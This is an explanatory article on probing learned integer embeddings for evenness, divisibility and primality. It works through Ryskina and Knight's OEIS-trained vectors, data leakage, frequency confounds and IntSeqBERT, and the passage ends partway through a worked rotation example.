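# Probing Learned Integer Embeddings for Primality, Divisibility and Other Number-Theoretic Properties

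## How integers become vectors and how a probe reads them

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of real numbers, so a model that takes in text or number sequences must first turn each symbol into a vector. Many models do this for whole integers, so 12 and 13 each have their own vector, with values learned in training. The vector e(n) that a model stores for the integer n is called its integer embedding. Researchers have asked how much number theory these vectors encode, for example whether one can tell from e(n) alone if n is even, divisible by 3, or prime.

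Researchers usually test whether integer vectors encode a property, such as primality, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the finished vectors. Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, probed vectors learned from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large database of number sequences. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, probed language models' vectors for number tokens, which are integers that the tokenizer keeps whole when it splits text into units.

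### A table with one row per integer

An embedding layer is a lookup table. Each symbol has a row, and when "12" appears in the input, the model copies row "12" and passes it to the next layer. Fu and colleagues trained language models of about 300 million parameters, in which each row holds 1,024 numbers. They used Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own row and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits.

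The rows start out random, as *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes for small networks that learn arithmetic. Training then nudges them. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, write the change to one row, under the simplest kind of training, as

change in e(n) = −η · (gradient of the loss with respect to e(n)) − ηλ · e(n)

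Here the loss measures the model's errors, η is the step size, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every value towards zero. The gradient term is zero for any training batch that lacks the integer n, at least when the table is used only for the model's input, but the decay term still applies. A rare integer therefore gets few informative updates, and its row may contain little information for a probe to read.

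The updates tend to give similar vectors to symbols with similar surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with word counts in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. "Cherry" and "strawberry" both occur near "pie", while "digital" and "information" both occur near "computer", so the counts alone are enough to separate the fruit words from the computing words. Counting also works for integers. Suppose the training data consist of three short sequences: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10; 1, 3, 5, 7, 9; and 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. Recording which sequences each integer occurs in gives it a crude embedding with three components.

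| Integer | In 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | In 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | In 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vectors for 5 and 7 are identical, as are those for 4 and 8, and the first column alone separates even from odd without any division. Practical methods start from far bigger tables and compress them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word-embedding methods such as word2vec in effect keep the strongest patterns in a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict.

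Before training, the symbol "7" carries no arithmetic information. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables in which each number was an abstract symbol, and they noticed that a multiplication table can then be identical to an addition table with its symbols renamed. For example, a table might multiply the numbers 1 to 10 and keep only the remainder after division by 11. Since 7 × 7 = 49 leaves 5, one entry is "7, 7 → 5". Each number in this table is also the remainder of a power of 6, with 6³ leaving 7 and 6⁶ leaving 5. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so replacing each symbol with its exponent turns the entry into 3 + 3 = 6 and the whole table into the addition table for remainders after division by 10. The symbols alone therefore don't determine whether "7" stands for 7 in a multiplication table or 3 in an addition table.

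AlquBoj and colleagues gave a small network its two operands as plain magnitudes, with no embedding table. It learned modular addition but failed to generalise on multiplication. With an embedding table, the network had to learn what each symbol meant from scratch, but it generalised on both operations after a delay. When Power and colleagues plotted the output vectors of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

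### Fitting the probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to look at the layers inside a network. For integers the procedure runs as follows. The researcher freezes the vectors, so that nothing in the later steps can alter them, and labels each integer: y(n) = 1 if n has the property, 0 if it does not. Then comes the fit. Logistic regression, the usual choice, computes

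p(n) = σ(w · e(n) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The product w · e(n) is a weighted sum of the vector's components, b is an offset, and σ maps their total to a probability between 0 and 1. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. If the total is 2, the probe gives the property a probability of 0.88. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy small, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). A probability of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the integer has the property and 2.13 if it doesn't.

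Some properties have more than two values. To predict n mod 10, the remainder when n is divided by 10, the probe uses a separate weight vector and offset for each of the ten possible remainders, and predicts the remainder with the highest sum. During fitting, the softmax function turns the ten sums into probabilities. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes this set-up as standard.

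The last and most important step is to test the probe on integers left out of the fit. With 1,024 components and 1,000 integers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the fitted integers is not evidence that the embeddings encode the property. Ryskina and Knight fitted on 1 to 1000 and tested on 1001 to 2000, so a pattern had to carry over to larger numbers. Fu and colleagues split the number tokens into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after fitting on the other nine, which leaves most test integers with close neighbours in the fit. Further checks, such as running the same probe on meaningless labels, catch problems that a held-out test can miss.

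### What counts as a good score

Raw accuracy can make a probe look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. There are 135 primes between 1001 and 2000, so a "probe" that ignores the vectors and always outputs "not prime" is right for 865 of the 1,000 integers. The majority baseline for primality on this range is therefore 86.5%, compared with 66.7% for divisibility by 3 and 50% for evenness. An accuracy of 80% is well above the baseline for evenness but below it for primality.

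Cohen's kappa puts such scores on one scale:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

When m remainders are equally common, chance accuracy is 1/m, and Fu and colleagues use this form of kappa. Suppose a probe gets 55% of its test integers right. For n mod 10, κ = (0.55 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 50%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. For evenness, the same accuracy gives κ = (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 10%. Kappa is negative when a probe does worse than chance.

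When the classes are unequal, chance agreement depends on how often the probe gives each answer. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of the integers from 1001 to 2000 and outputs "prime" for 13.5% of them, which is the true share of primes. Random answers in those proportions would be right 0.865² + 0.135² = 76.6% of the time, so κ = (0.95 − 0.766) / 0.234, or about 79%. A probe that always outputs "not prime" has a κ of exactly 0.

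### Remainders, digits and primes

Dividing n by m leaves a remainder between 0 and m − 1, written n mod m. For example, 17 mod 5 is 2. All integers with the same remainder form a residue class. When the remainder is 0, m divides n. Predicting n mod 3 is therefore harder than predicting divisibility by 3, because the probe must also distinguish remainder 1 from remainder 2.

Some remainders are built from smaller ones. The Chinese Remainder Theorem states that if a and b have no common factor above 1, then n mod a and n mod b together fix n mod ab, and every pair of remainders occurs. For 10 = 2 × 5 the pairs are these:

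| n mod 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n mod 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Whether a number is even or odd and its remainder on division by 5 together determine its last digit. For example, an odd number with remainder 2 on division by 5 must end in 7. Vectors that encode both properties therefore also encode the last digit, even if training did not require it. Remainders on division by 4, 8 or 16 cannot be derived from remainders on division by smaller numbers in this way, because 2 is the only prime factor of 4, 8 and 16.

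Remainders go round and round, so a circle is a natural place to put them. Assign to n the point

(cos 2πn/m, sin 2πn/m)

With m = 10, the integers 7, 17, 27 and 107 all map to the point at 252 degrees, (−0.31, −0.95). Adding 1 to an integer rotates its point by 36 degrees. A linear probe can easily read the remainder from this circle. If its weights for remainder r are the coordinates of r's own point, the weighted sum is cos(2π(n − r)/m), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when r is the remainder of n. Such circles can arise without any arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues proved, for simple embedding models, that if the tendency of two words to occur together depends only on their distance around a cycle, the main coordinates of the vectors are cosines and sines. The months of the year nearly meet this condition in ordinary text.

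Written numbers make some remainders much cheaper than others.

| Divisor | Decimal digits that settle divisibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 | the last | each divides 10 |
| 4 | the last two | 4 divides 100 |
| 8 | the last three | 8 divides 1,000 |
| 3 | all, through their sum | every power of 10 leaves remainder 1 |
| 7 | all, with weights | powers of 10 leave 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, then repeat |

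For 371, the test for 7 gives 1 × 1 + 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 28, a multiple of 7, so 7 divides 371. No power of 10 is a multiple of 3 or 7, so raising any single digit by 1 changes the remainder, and the final digits alone are not enough to test for either divisor. Whether the final digits are enough matters for models that build a vector partly from pieces of the written number. Ryskina and Knight give divisibility by 4 as an example of what digits can reveal.

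"Powers of two" can refer to two different properties. One is divisibility by 4, 8 or 16, which recurs every 4, 8 or 16 integers. The other is being equal to 2^k for some whole number k, which is true of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with gaps that double each time. The number 24 is divisible by 8 but is not a power of two. Both properties are easy to spot in binary. The three final zeros of 24, written 11000, show that it is divisible by 8, while a power of two has a single 1 followed only by zeros. Being a power of two is a nearly hopeless probing target on the range from 1001 to 2000, because 1024 is the only example and a probe that always outputs "no" is 99.9% accurate.

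Primality is not periodic. Suppose that, from some point on, n and n + m were always both prime or both not prime. For any prime p beyond that point, p + m, p + 2m and so on would all be prime, including p + pm. But p + pm equals p(1 + m), which is not prime. Remainders from a fixed, finite set of divisors therefore can't decide primality for all integers, but they can over a limited range. For example, an integer from 2 to 2000 is prime exactly when it is not divisible by any of the fourteen primes up to 43, other than itself. A probe that scores well on primality might have learned to detect little more than divisibility by a few small primes.

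### Present, readable, used

A good probe score can support three claims of very different strength: that the information is present in the vector, that a linear probe can read it, and that the model uses it.

If no two rows of the embedding table are identical, e(n) determines n and therefore every property of n. A lookup table that matched each vector to its integer would predict primality perfectly, even if the rows were random. Flexible probes have a similar problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a complex probe may compute the property itself from other signals. For example, if the vectors recorded only size, with 1, 2, 3 and so on placed in order along a line, a large enough network could learn to work out evenness from position over a limited range, but a linear probe could not, because it can only divide the line at one point.

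A linear probe tests only whether a property can be read linearly, so it can miss information that the vectors contain. On the circle for n mod 10, a linear probe with ten outputs identifies all ten remainders perfectly, so the vectors also determine whether n is even. But even and odd numbers alternate around the circle, and a linear probe for evenness alone can only divide it with one straight line, which classifies at most six of the ten points correctly. If the vectors had another coordinate, +1 for even and −1 for odd, the same probe would score 100%.

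A low probe score does not prove that the model lacks the property, as Barez and colleagues and Lee and colleagues agree. Sometimes the researcher has chosen the wrong label. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on games of Othello, where linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. They argue that any claim of linear readability should name the model, the place in the model, the property and the set of inputs. For example, "language models encode evenness" is too vague to refute, but researchers can test a stated accuracy for evenness on the integers 0 to 999 in one model's embedding table.

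A probe can't show whether the model uses the information, because it reads only the vectors and not what later layers do with them. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can hold leftover information that no later computation uses. Showing use requires an intervention. If one moves the vector for 12 to the "odd" side of the probe's line and changes nothing else, a model that relies on that direction should start to treat 12 as odd.

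## Vectors learned from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the first terms of several hundred thousand sequences, including the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. Ryskina and Knight treated each sequence as a sentence and each integer as a word, then applied standard word-embedding methods to test whether a model can learn properties such as primality purely from which integers occur together.

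### The data and the vectors

Ryskina and Knight trained their vectors on a file that, according to the OEIS's *Download* page, has one sequence per line and no names. The primes appear in it as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, without the word "prime". In July 2020 the file held about 336,000 sequences, with an average of 43 terms each. Ryskina and Knight trained on 90% of the sequences, which contain about 13 million integers, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The training set has 1.5 million different integers, but 83% occur only once. They replaced every integer that occurred fewer than three times with a single "unknown" symbol, which left 133,004 integers with their own vectors.

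They used three methods. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one term at a time and predicts the next. Its integer vectors are the rows of its embedding table. The paper gives their length as 100 but also discusses their 156th component, so the true length was probably 200, the size of the network's hidden layers. Knight and Ryskina's patent on the method, *Number Embedding Application System* (2022), also uses 200 components as its example.

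Latent semantic analysis (LSA) starts from a table of how often each integer appears in each sequence, like the one above for three short sequences. It then compresses the table so that each integer is represented by at most 65 numbers. LSA ignores the order of the terms in a sequence.

FastText, the third method, learns vectors that predict an integer's neighbours. For each integer c it keeps a second vector u(c), which represents c as a neighbour, and it scores a pair as

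score(n, c) = σ(e(n) · u(c))

Training raises this score for integers that occur within a few places of each other and lowers it for randomly drawn pairs. Integers with the same neighbours therefore end up with similar vectors.

Ryskina and Knight trained two versions of FastText. The plain version gives each integer, such as 1024, a single vector and ignores its digits. The other averages a vector for the whole number with vectors for pieces of the written number, each three to six characters long. FastText normally counts the end of a word as a character, so one of these pieces is "24" at the end of the number, which 1024 shares with 324 and 924.

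For comparison, Ryskina and Knight took integer vectors from three models that other researchers had trained on English text. GloVe was trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, a skip-gram model on about 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and a second FastText model on 16 billion tokens of Wikipedia, news and other web pages. The smallest of these collections is nearly 200 times the size of the OEIS training data.

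### Accuracy on 1001 to 2000

The accuracies below are for probes fitted to the whole vectors of the integers 1 to 1000. Ryskina and Knight also fitted probes to one component at a time.

| Vectors | Evenness | Divisibility by 3 | Divisibility by 4 | Primality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| GloVe, English text | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Skip-gram, English text | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
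| FastText, English text | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, OEIS | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| LSA, OEIS | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| FastText, OEIS, with digit pieces | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FastText, OEIS, without digit pieces | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The FastText vectors trained on OEIS do best by a wide margin. A rounded score of 1.00 means at most about five mistakes on the 1,000 test integers.

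The LSTM results are more uneven than they look because the baselines differ so much. The LSTM probe makes 86% fewer mistakes than the majority baseline on evenness, 63% fewer on primality, 24% fewer on divisibility by 4 and only 13% fewer on divisibility by 3.

Digit pieces raise FastText's accuracy on divisibility by 4 from 0.98 to 1.00 but lower it on divisibility by 3 from 0.98 to 0.94. This fits the digit rules above, since a number's last digits determine whether it is divisible by 4 but not whether it is divisible by 3. The digits are not necessary for high accuracy, since the plain version had no access to them and still scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all four properties.

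Ryskina and Knight describe the text-trained vectors and LSA as roughly on par with the baseline. This is true of the skip-gram vectors, but GloVe scores 0.76 on evenness, well above the baseline of 0.50, and some other scores are far below the baseline. The FastText vectors trained on English score 0.62 on primality, which means about 380 mistakes. Only 135 of the test integers are prime, so at least about 245 of the mistakes are non-primes labelled prime. This is probably because English text uses many of the integers from 1001 to 2000 as years, so they appear in different contexts from smaller integers, and a pattern fitted on 1 to 1000 may not hold for them.

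Ryskina and Knight also joined the English FastText vectors to the OEIS vectors with digit pieces. The four accuracies are the same as for the OEIS vectors alone, although they mention further improvements.

### Size

Text-trained vectors do much better on size. Ryskina and Knight fitted linear regressions, which predict a number instead of a class, to recover the integer's value and its number of digits. They scored them by

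R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

This is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a regression that always outputs the mean.

| Vectors | R² for value | R² for number of digits |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, English text | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Skip-gram, English text | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| FastText, English text | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, OEIS | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| LSA, OEIS | 0.55 | 0.53 |
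| FastText, OEIS, with digit pieces | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| FastText, OEIS, without digit pieces | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These are weaker tests than the accuracies above, because Ryskina and Knight fitted and scored the regressions on the same integers, 1 to 2000. Random 300-component vectors fitted this way would have an expected R² of about 0.15, so overfitting can't explain a score of 0.99. But the scores don't show that the regressions would work above 2000. The digit-count task is also narrower than it sounds, since 1,901 of the 2,000 integers have three or four digits.

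Still, the OEIS FastText vectors encode both size and divisibility, unlike the vectors in the first table. Those were learned from English text, where integers of similar size appear in similar contexts, and they encode size very well but divisibility badly.

### Finding more integers of the same kind

Ryskina and Knight also tested the vectors without fitting a probe. They averaged the vectors of a small "seed set" of integers and ranked other integers by the cosine similarity of their vectors to that average. Cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), is 1 when two vectors a and b point the same way. The table gives the six highest-ranked integers for each of three seed sets, using FastText with digit pieces.

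| Seed set | Trained on OEIS | Trained on English text |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 13, 29 | 19, 7, 17, 3, 9, 23 | 26, 12, 28, 14, 27, 15 |
| 73, 97, 83 | 79, 71, 67, 89, 77, 103 | 82, 81, 78, 84, 76, 79 |
| 729, 1024, 243 | 2187, 81, 256, 64, 27, 512 | 768, 256, 640, 840, 384, 216 |

For each of the first two sets, the OEIS vectors give five primes and one mistake, which is 9 for the first set and 77 for the second. For the third, all six results are powers of 2 or 3, like the seeds. The English vectors mostly give integers of about the same size, although 768 and 640 may appear because they often occur near 1024 in descriptions of computer screens.

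The first set also shows that the similarity is coarse. The primes 5, 13 and 29 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, but four of the five primes that the OEIS vectors return leave remainder 3. The vectors seem to group small primes in general, rather than primes that leave remainder 1. The three example sets were chosen, so they illustrate what the vectors can do but don't measure how often they succeed.

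They are also the only evidence in the paper on powers of two, which the usual split cannot test because 1024 is its only positive case. Testing on larger numbers doesn't help much, because for any N there is exactly one power of two above N and up to 2N, and there are only 20 below a million.

The vectors were less useful for puzzles. Ryskina and Knight collected 79 multiple-choice analogies, such as "42 is to 56 as 72 is to what?" (the answer is 90, because the numbers are 6 × 7, 7 × 8, 8 × 9 and 9 × 10). For "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed e(c) − e(a) + e(b) and chose the option with the most similar vector. The OEIS FastText vectors got 34% right, compared with 28% for random choice, a difference of only about five questions. The LSTM predicted the next term correctly for 14% of the held-out OEIS sequences. Looking up the last five terms in OEIS and choosing the most common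 continuation was correct for 12%.

### What the split does not hold out

The probe is trained without the labels of the test integers, 1001 to 2000. But their vectors were learned from OEIS along with all the others, and OEIS contains many lists of primes.

OEIS's *A000040 as a simple table*, the main list of primes, stops short of the probe's test range. It ends at 271, the 58th prime, because OEIS entries store only their first terms. Sparser lists of primes do reach the test range. OEIS's *Lesser of twin primes* lists primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, and its 51 stored terms run from 3 to 1607, with 35 in the probe's fitting range and 16 in its test range. Another OEIS entry has 23 primes below 1,000 and 13 in the test range, five of which also appear in the twin-prime list.

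A short stretch of the twin-prime list, 857, 881, 1019, 1031, shows how such lists can affect the probe's score. FastText raises the scores of 881 and 1019 with the same neighbours, so their vectors become more alike. The probe learns from the label of 881 that vectors in this region belong to primes. It then classifies 1019 correctly, although neither FastText nor the probe has done any division. This is a form of leakage, because the lists of primes work almost like labels and so put information about the test answers into the training data.

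The same can happen with divisibility. For example, the sequence of three times the squares (3, 12, 27, 48, ...) passes 1,000 at its 19th term. All its terms are multiples of 3, so it puts test integers that are divisible by 3 next to smaller multiples of 3.

Leakage doesn't undermine Ryskina and Knight's conclusion. They asked whether the properties of integers can be learned from the sequences they appear in, and the FastText scores show that they can. But the scores don't show that the vectors reflect a rule for recognising a prime that appears in no list of primes. A stricter experiment would delete the test integers from every all-prime list, train new vectors, and then probe them. The test integers would have to stay in other sequences, because an integer that never occurs in training gets no vector of its own, except from FastText with digit pieces.

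The LSTM vectors score 0.95 on primality but only 0.71 on divisibility by 3. If the primality probe worked by ruling out divisors, one would expect the vectors to encode divisibility by 3, which rules out more of the odd integers than any other prime. Even knowing whether 2 or 3 divides each integer would not be enough, because primes are a minority of the test integers that neither divides, and the best guess for each would still be "not prime". This suggests that the LSTM vectors reflect the tendency of primes to appear in the same sequences more than their lack of divisors. Ryskina and Knight did not test this inference, which rests on two scores, and the vectors might encode divisibility by 3 in a form that a linear probe misses.

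Leakage in the data also doesn't guarantee a high score. The table that LSA compresses records which sequences, including the lists of primes, contain each integer, but the LSA probe only matches the baseline on primality. This is possibly because small integers dominate the counts, so the 65 remaining components mostly describe them.

### Frequency as a rival explanation

Primes might also stand out because they occur in OEIS more often than other integers of similar size. According to an OEIS wiki page, Philippe Guglielmetti searched in 2008 for the smallest positive integer missing from the stored terms, which was then 8795. The search led to a plot of N(n), the number of times the integer n occurs in the database. N(n) falls steeply as n grows, but the points split into two bands with a thin zone between them.

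Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil (2013), in *Sloane's Gap*, studied this zone and named it after Sloane. They fitted the overall decline as

ln N(n) ≈ 14.76 − 1.33 ln n

which gives about 263 occurrences for an integer near 1,000 and 105 for one near 2,000. Individual integers can be far from the curve. In August 2012, 1728 (which is 12³) occurred 854 times, 1729 occurred 470 times and 1730 only 148 times.

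Gauvrit and colleagues then drew a line along the gap for the integers from 301 to 10,000. Of the 1,167 primes in this range, 1,164 (99.7%) lie above the line, while 92.9% of the non-primes lie below it. Most of the non-primes above the line are squares or numbers with many factors.

Gauvrit and colleagues tested whether simplicity alone could produce the gap by building random formulas from addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring, then counting how often each number appeared among the eight million results. The counts declined in much the same way but showed no gap. They conclude that the gap has a social cause, because mathematicians are especially interested in primes and some other kinds of integers and submit more sequences that contain them.

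Word vectors are known to encode word frequency. According to *FRAGE* (2018), more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare words. Rare words receive few updates during training, so their vectors stay close to their initial values, while those of common words move away. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated frequency from meaning by replacing occurrences of one word, such as "the", with a series of artificial words, each half as common as the one before. The direction of the vectors changed steadily from the most common artificial word to the rarest.

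A frequency test that calls every integer above the line prime, and every other integer composite, would be right for about 94% of the integers from 301 to 10,000, against a baseline of 88%. On the probe's test range, 1001 to 2000, its accuracy would be 95 to 96%. Gauvrit and colleagues placed the line so that about 18% of nearby integers lie above it, which would be roughly 180 integers in this range. These include all 135 primes, so the test would wrongly call about 45 integers prime.

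The LSTM probe scored 95%. A vector that recorded only an integer's size and frequency could therefore do as well as the LSTM's, with no information about divisors or about which integers occur together. It would need size because the line falls as n grows. This estimate is rough, since the line comes from the 2009 OEIS and Ryskina and Knight used the 2020 version. But it means we can't tell from the LSTM's primality score whether its vectors encode primality itself.

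Frequency alone does not explain the FastText scores. A probe that relied on it would confuse primes with frequent non-primes such as 1728 and make about 45 mistakes, while the FastText probes make at most five. It is also not obvious how a probe could use the gap to recognise multiples of 3, on which FastText reaches 0.98. Comparing primes only with non-primes that occur equally often would test this directly.

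### Predicting the remainders of hidden terms

A related question is how well a missing term can be predicted from the rest of its sequence. To address it, *IntSeqBERT* (Nakasho, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 220,000 OEIS sequences. During training, 15% of the terms are hidden, and the model predicts each hidden term's size, sign and remainders on division by every number from 2 to 101.

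IntSeqBERT represents each visible term using a fixed calculation rather than an embedding table for integers. The calculation gives the term's approximate size on a logarithmic scale and, for each of the 100 divisors, a point on a circle that represents the remainder, like the circle for n mod 10 above. The network therefore receives the remainders of the visible terms as input and doesn't have to compute them.

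Nakasho compared it with two other models of the same general design. One has a learned vector for each integer from 0 to 19,999 and treats all other integers as unknown. The other receives only the size and sign of each visible term. The table shows how often the largest version of each model correctly predicted the remainder of a hidden term.

| Divisor | Uniform guessing | IntSeqBERT | Learned vectors | Size and sign only |
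|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85.65% | 81.40% | 72.13% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 72.62% | 65.22% | 53.72% |
| 10 | 10% | 58.38% | 49.25% | 39.47% |
| 96 | 1.0% | 51.82% | 47.29% | 34.44% |

The model given only size and sign does surprisingly well, but size alone can identify a small integer. The logarithms of 7 and 8 are easy to tell apart, and more than half of the terms in the data are below 100.

Nakasho also compared the divisors by their normalised information gain:

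gain(m) = 1 − (average cross-entropy for n mod m) / ln m

Here ln m is the cross-entropy of a model that gives all m remainders the same probability. The gain is 0 for such a model and 1 for one that is always certain and correct. IntSeqBERT's gain is highest for m = 96, at 0.629, and is 0.628 for m = 2.

Across the 100 divisors, the gain has a correlation of −0.851 with φ(m)/m, the fraction of integers from 1 to m that share no factor with m other than 1. This fraction is the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes p that divide m, so it is low when m has several small prime factors. It is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for 96 = 2⁵ × 3, and 96/97 for the prime 97. Judged by the gain, remainders therefore tend to be easier to predict for divisors such as 96 than for large primes.

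Nakasho attributes this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because n mod 96 combines the information in n mod 32 and n mod 3. But combining them does not by itself make prediction easier, because if a model predicted the two remainders independently, its gain for 96 would be a weighted average of its gains for 32 and 3. The correlation may therefore arise mostly because remainders on division by powers of 2 and 3 are more predictable than those for large primes. A model could also achieve part of the gain without using context. The formula compares the model with uniform guessing, so if more than one in 96 OEIS terms is a multiple of 96, the model can gain by learning how common each remainder is.

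IntSeqBERT's 85.65% accuracy for evenness therefore measures something different from the 93% that Ryskina and Knight's probe reached with LSTM vectors. The probe receives the vector of a known integer, such as 1019, which is always odd, so a mistake means that the probe failed to read this from the vector. IntSeqBERT has to predict whether a missing term is even from the terms around it. This is easy in 2, 4, ?, 8, but in an irregular sequence even a perfect model could fail. IntSeqBERT's accuracy therefore depends on how regular OEIS sequences are, as well as on what the model has learned. Nakasho also notes that closely related sequences, such as the Fibonacci and Lucas numbers, may be split between the training and test data, which could make the test easier.

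The result does support the explanation that the FastText scores arise because integers with the same property tend to appear near similar terms. If the terms around an integer often reveal whether it is even, a method that learns vectors from those terms has the information needed to encode evenness. Nakasho's comparison model with learned vectors reached 81.40% on evenness without receiving any remainders, so it must have learned some of this regularity in training. Nakasho did not probe the model's vectors, so it is unclear whether the model stores evenness in its embedding table or computes it in later layers.

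## The "evenness neuron" and what one dimension can show

In the LSTM vectors, Ryskina and Knight noticed a single component that seems to record evenness by itself. Component 156 is positive for even integers and negative for odd ones, with a few exceptions up to 50. They call it an "evenness neuron". These are its values for the first ten integers:

| Odd integer | Component 156 | Even integer | Component 156 |
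|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.15** (exception) | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 5 | −0.08 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | −0.31 | 8 | 0.39 |
| 9 | −0.02 | 10 | 0.43 |

The exception is 1, which is odd but has a positive value. The even integers average 0.35 and the odd ones −0.06, so most of the odd values are near zero. A cut-off of 0.2 instead of 0 would classify all ten integers correctly, and a probe could find such a cut-off by adjusting its offset.

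The poster for the paper doesn't settle whether the vectors have 100 or 200 components, so the calculations below assume the likelier 200.

### One component against the whole vector

For their single-component probes, Ryskina and Knight chose the best component on the integers 1 to 1000 and tested it on 1001 to 2000. For evenness, where guessing scores 0.50, the accuracies were:

| Vectors | Best single component | Whole vector |
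|---|---|---|
| LSTM, OEIS | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| LSA, OEIS | 0.80 | 0.62 |

For the LSTM, predicting evenness from the single component gives about 310 mistakes, while using the whole vector gives about 70. Much of the information about evenness must therefore lie in other components. The pattern among small integers also holds poorly for larger ones, since even the component that did best up to 1000 gives the wrong answer for almost a third of the test integers.

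The LSA result is possible because a probe on the whole vector can fit at least as well as a probe on a single component and still do worse on larger integers. On the integers used for fitting, the whole-vector probe can always match the single-component probe's cross-entropy by giving every other component a weight of zero. This doesn't guarantee that it will do as well on larger integers, where the components may be related differently.

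A small example shows how this can happen. Let s be +1 for even integers and −1 for odd ones, and let t be random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose the vectors have two components:

first component = s + t

second component = t up to 1000, and t + 2 above 1000

Up to 1000, subtracting the second component from the first leaves exactly s, so the whole-vector probe learns to subtract and makes no mistakes. Above 1000, the same subtraction gives s − 2, which is −1 for even integers and −3 for odd ones. The probe therefore labels every integer in this range odd and scores 50%. A probe that uses only the first component can't do the subtraction, but the change above 1000 doesn't affect it, so it scores about 80% on both ranges.

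Something similar may have happened with LSA. Its vectors come from counts, and the fitted curve for OEIS predicts that an integer near 2000 appears only 40% as often as one near 1000. If the vectors shrink with the counts, the weighted sum shrinks too, while the probe's offset stays the same, so the probe puts more and more integers in the same class. Whatever the cause, the whole-vector score of 0.62 understates how well a weighted sum can predict evenness from the LSA vectors, because a sum with a single non-zero weight reaches 0.80.

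### Turning the axes

A single component's score also depends on the choice of axes, and for many models that choice is arbitrary. Let R be a rotation, a matrix that turns all vectors in the same way without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Rᵀ turns them back, so RᵀR changes nothing. Suppose the next layer of the model multiplies e(n) by a weight matrix W. Replacing every e(n) by R e(n), and W by WRᵀ, gives

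(WRᵀ)(R e(n)) = W e(n)

The next layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, so the model makes the same predictions for every input. An LSTM has several such weight matrices, but the same replacement works for each. FastText's vectors can also be rotated, because its training scores depend only on the products e(n) · u(c), which stay the same if R rotates both sets of vectors.

A probe on the whole vector isn't affected either. If the old probe used weights w, the new one can use Rw, because (Rw) · (R e(n)) = w · e(n). A penalty on the squared length of the weights doesn't change this, since w and Rw have the same length. But each single component is now a mixture of the old ones, so its score can change completely.

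Suppose each integer has two components. The first is +1 for even integers and −1 for odd ones, and the second is noise with a standard deviation of 3. The first component alone classifies every integer correctly. Turning the vectors by 45 degrees changes (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). With made-up noise values for four integers, this gives:

| Integer | Before | After | Sum of the new components |
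|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (1, −2.5) | (2.47, −1.06) | 1.41 |
| 13 | (−1, −3) | (1.41, −2.83) | −1.41 |
| 14 | (1, 4) | (−2.12, 3.54) | 1.41 |
| 15 | (−1, 2) | (−2.12, 0.71) | −1.41 |

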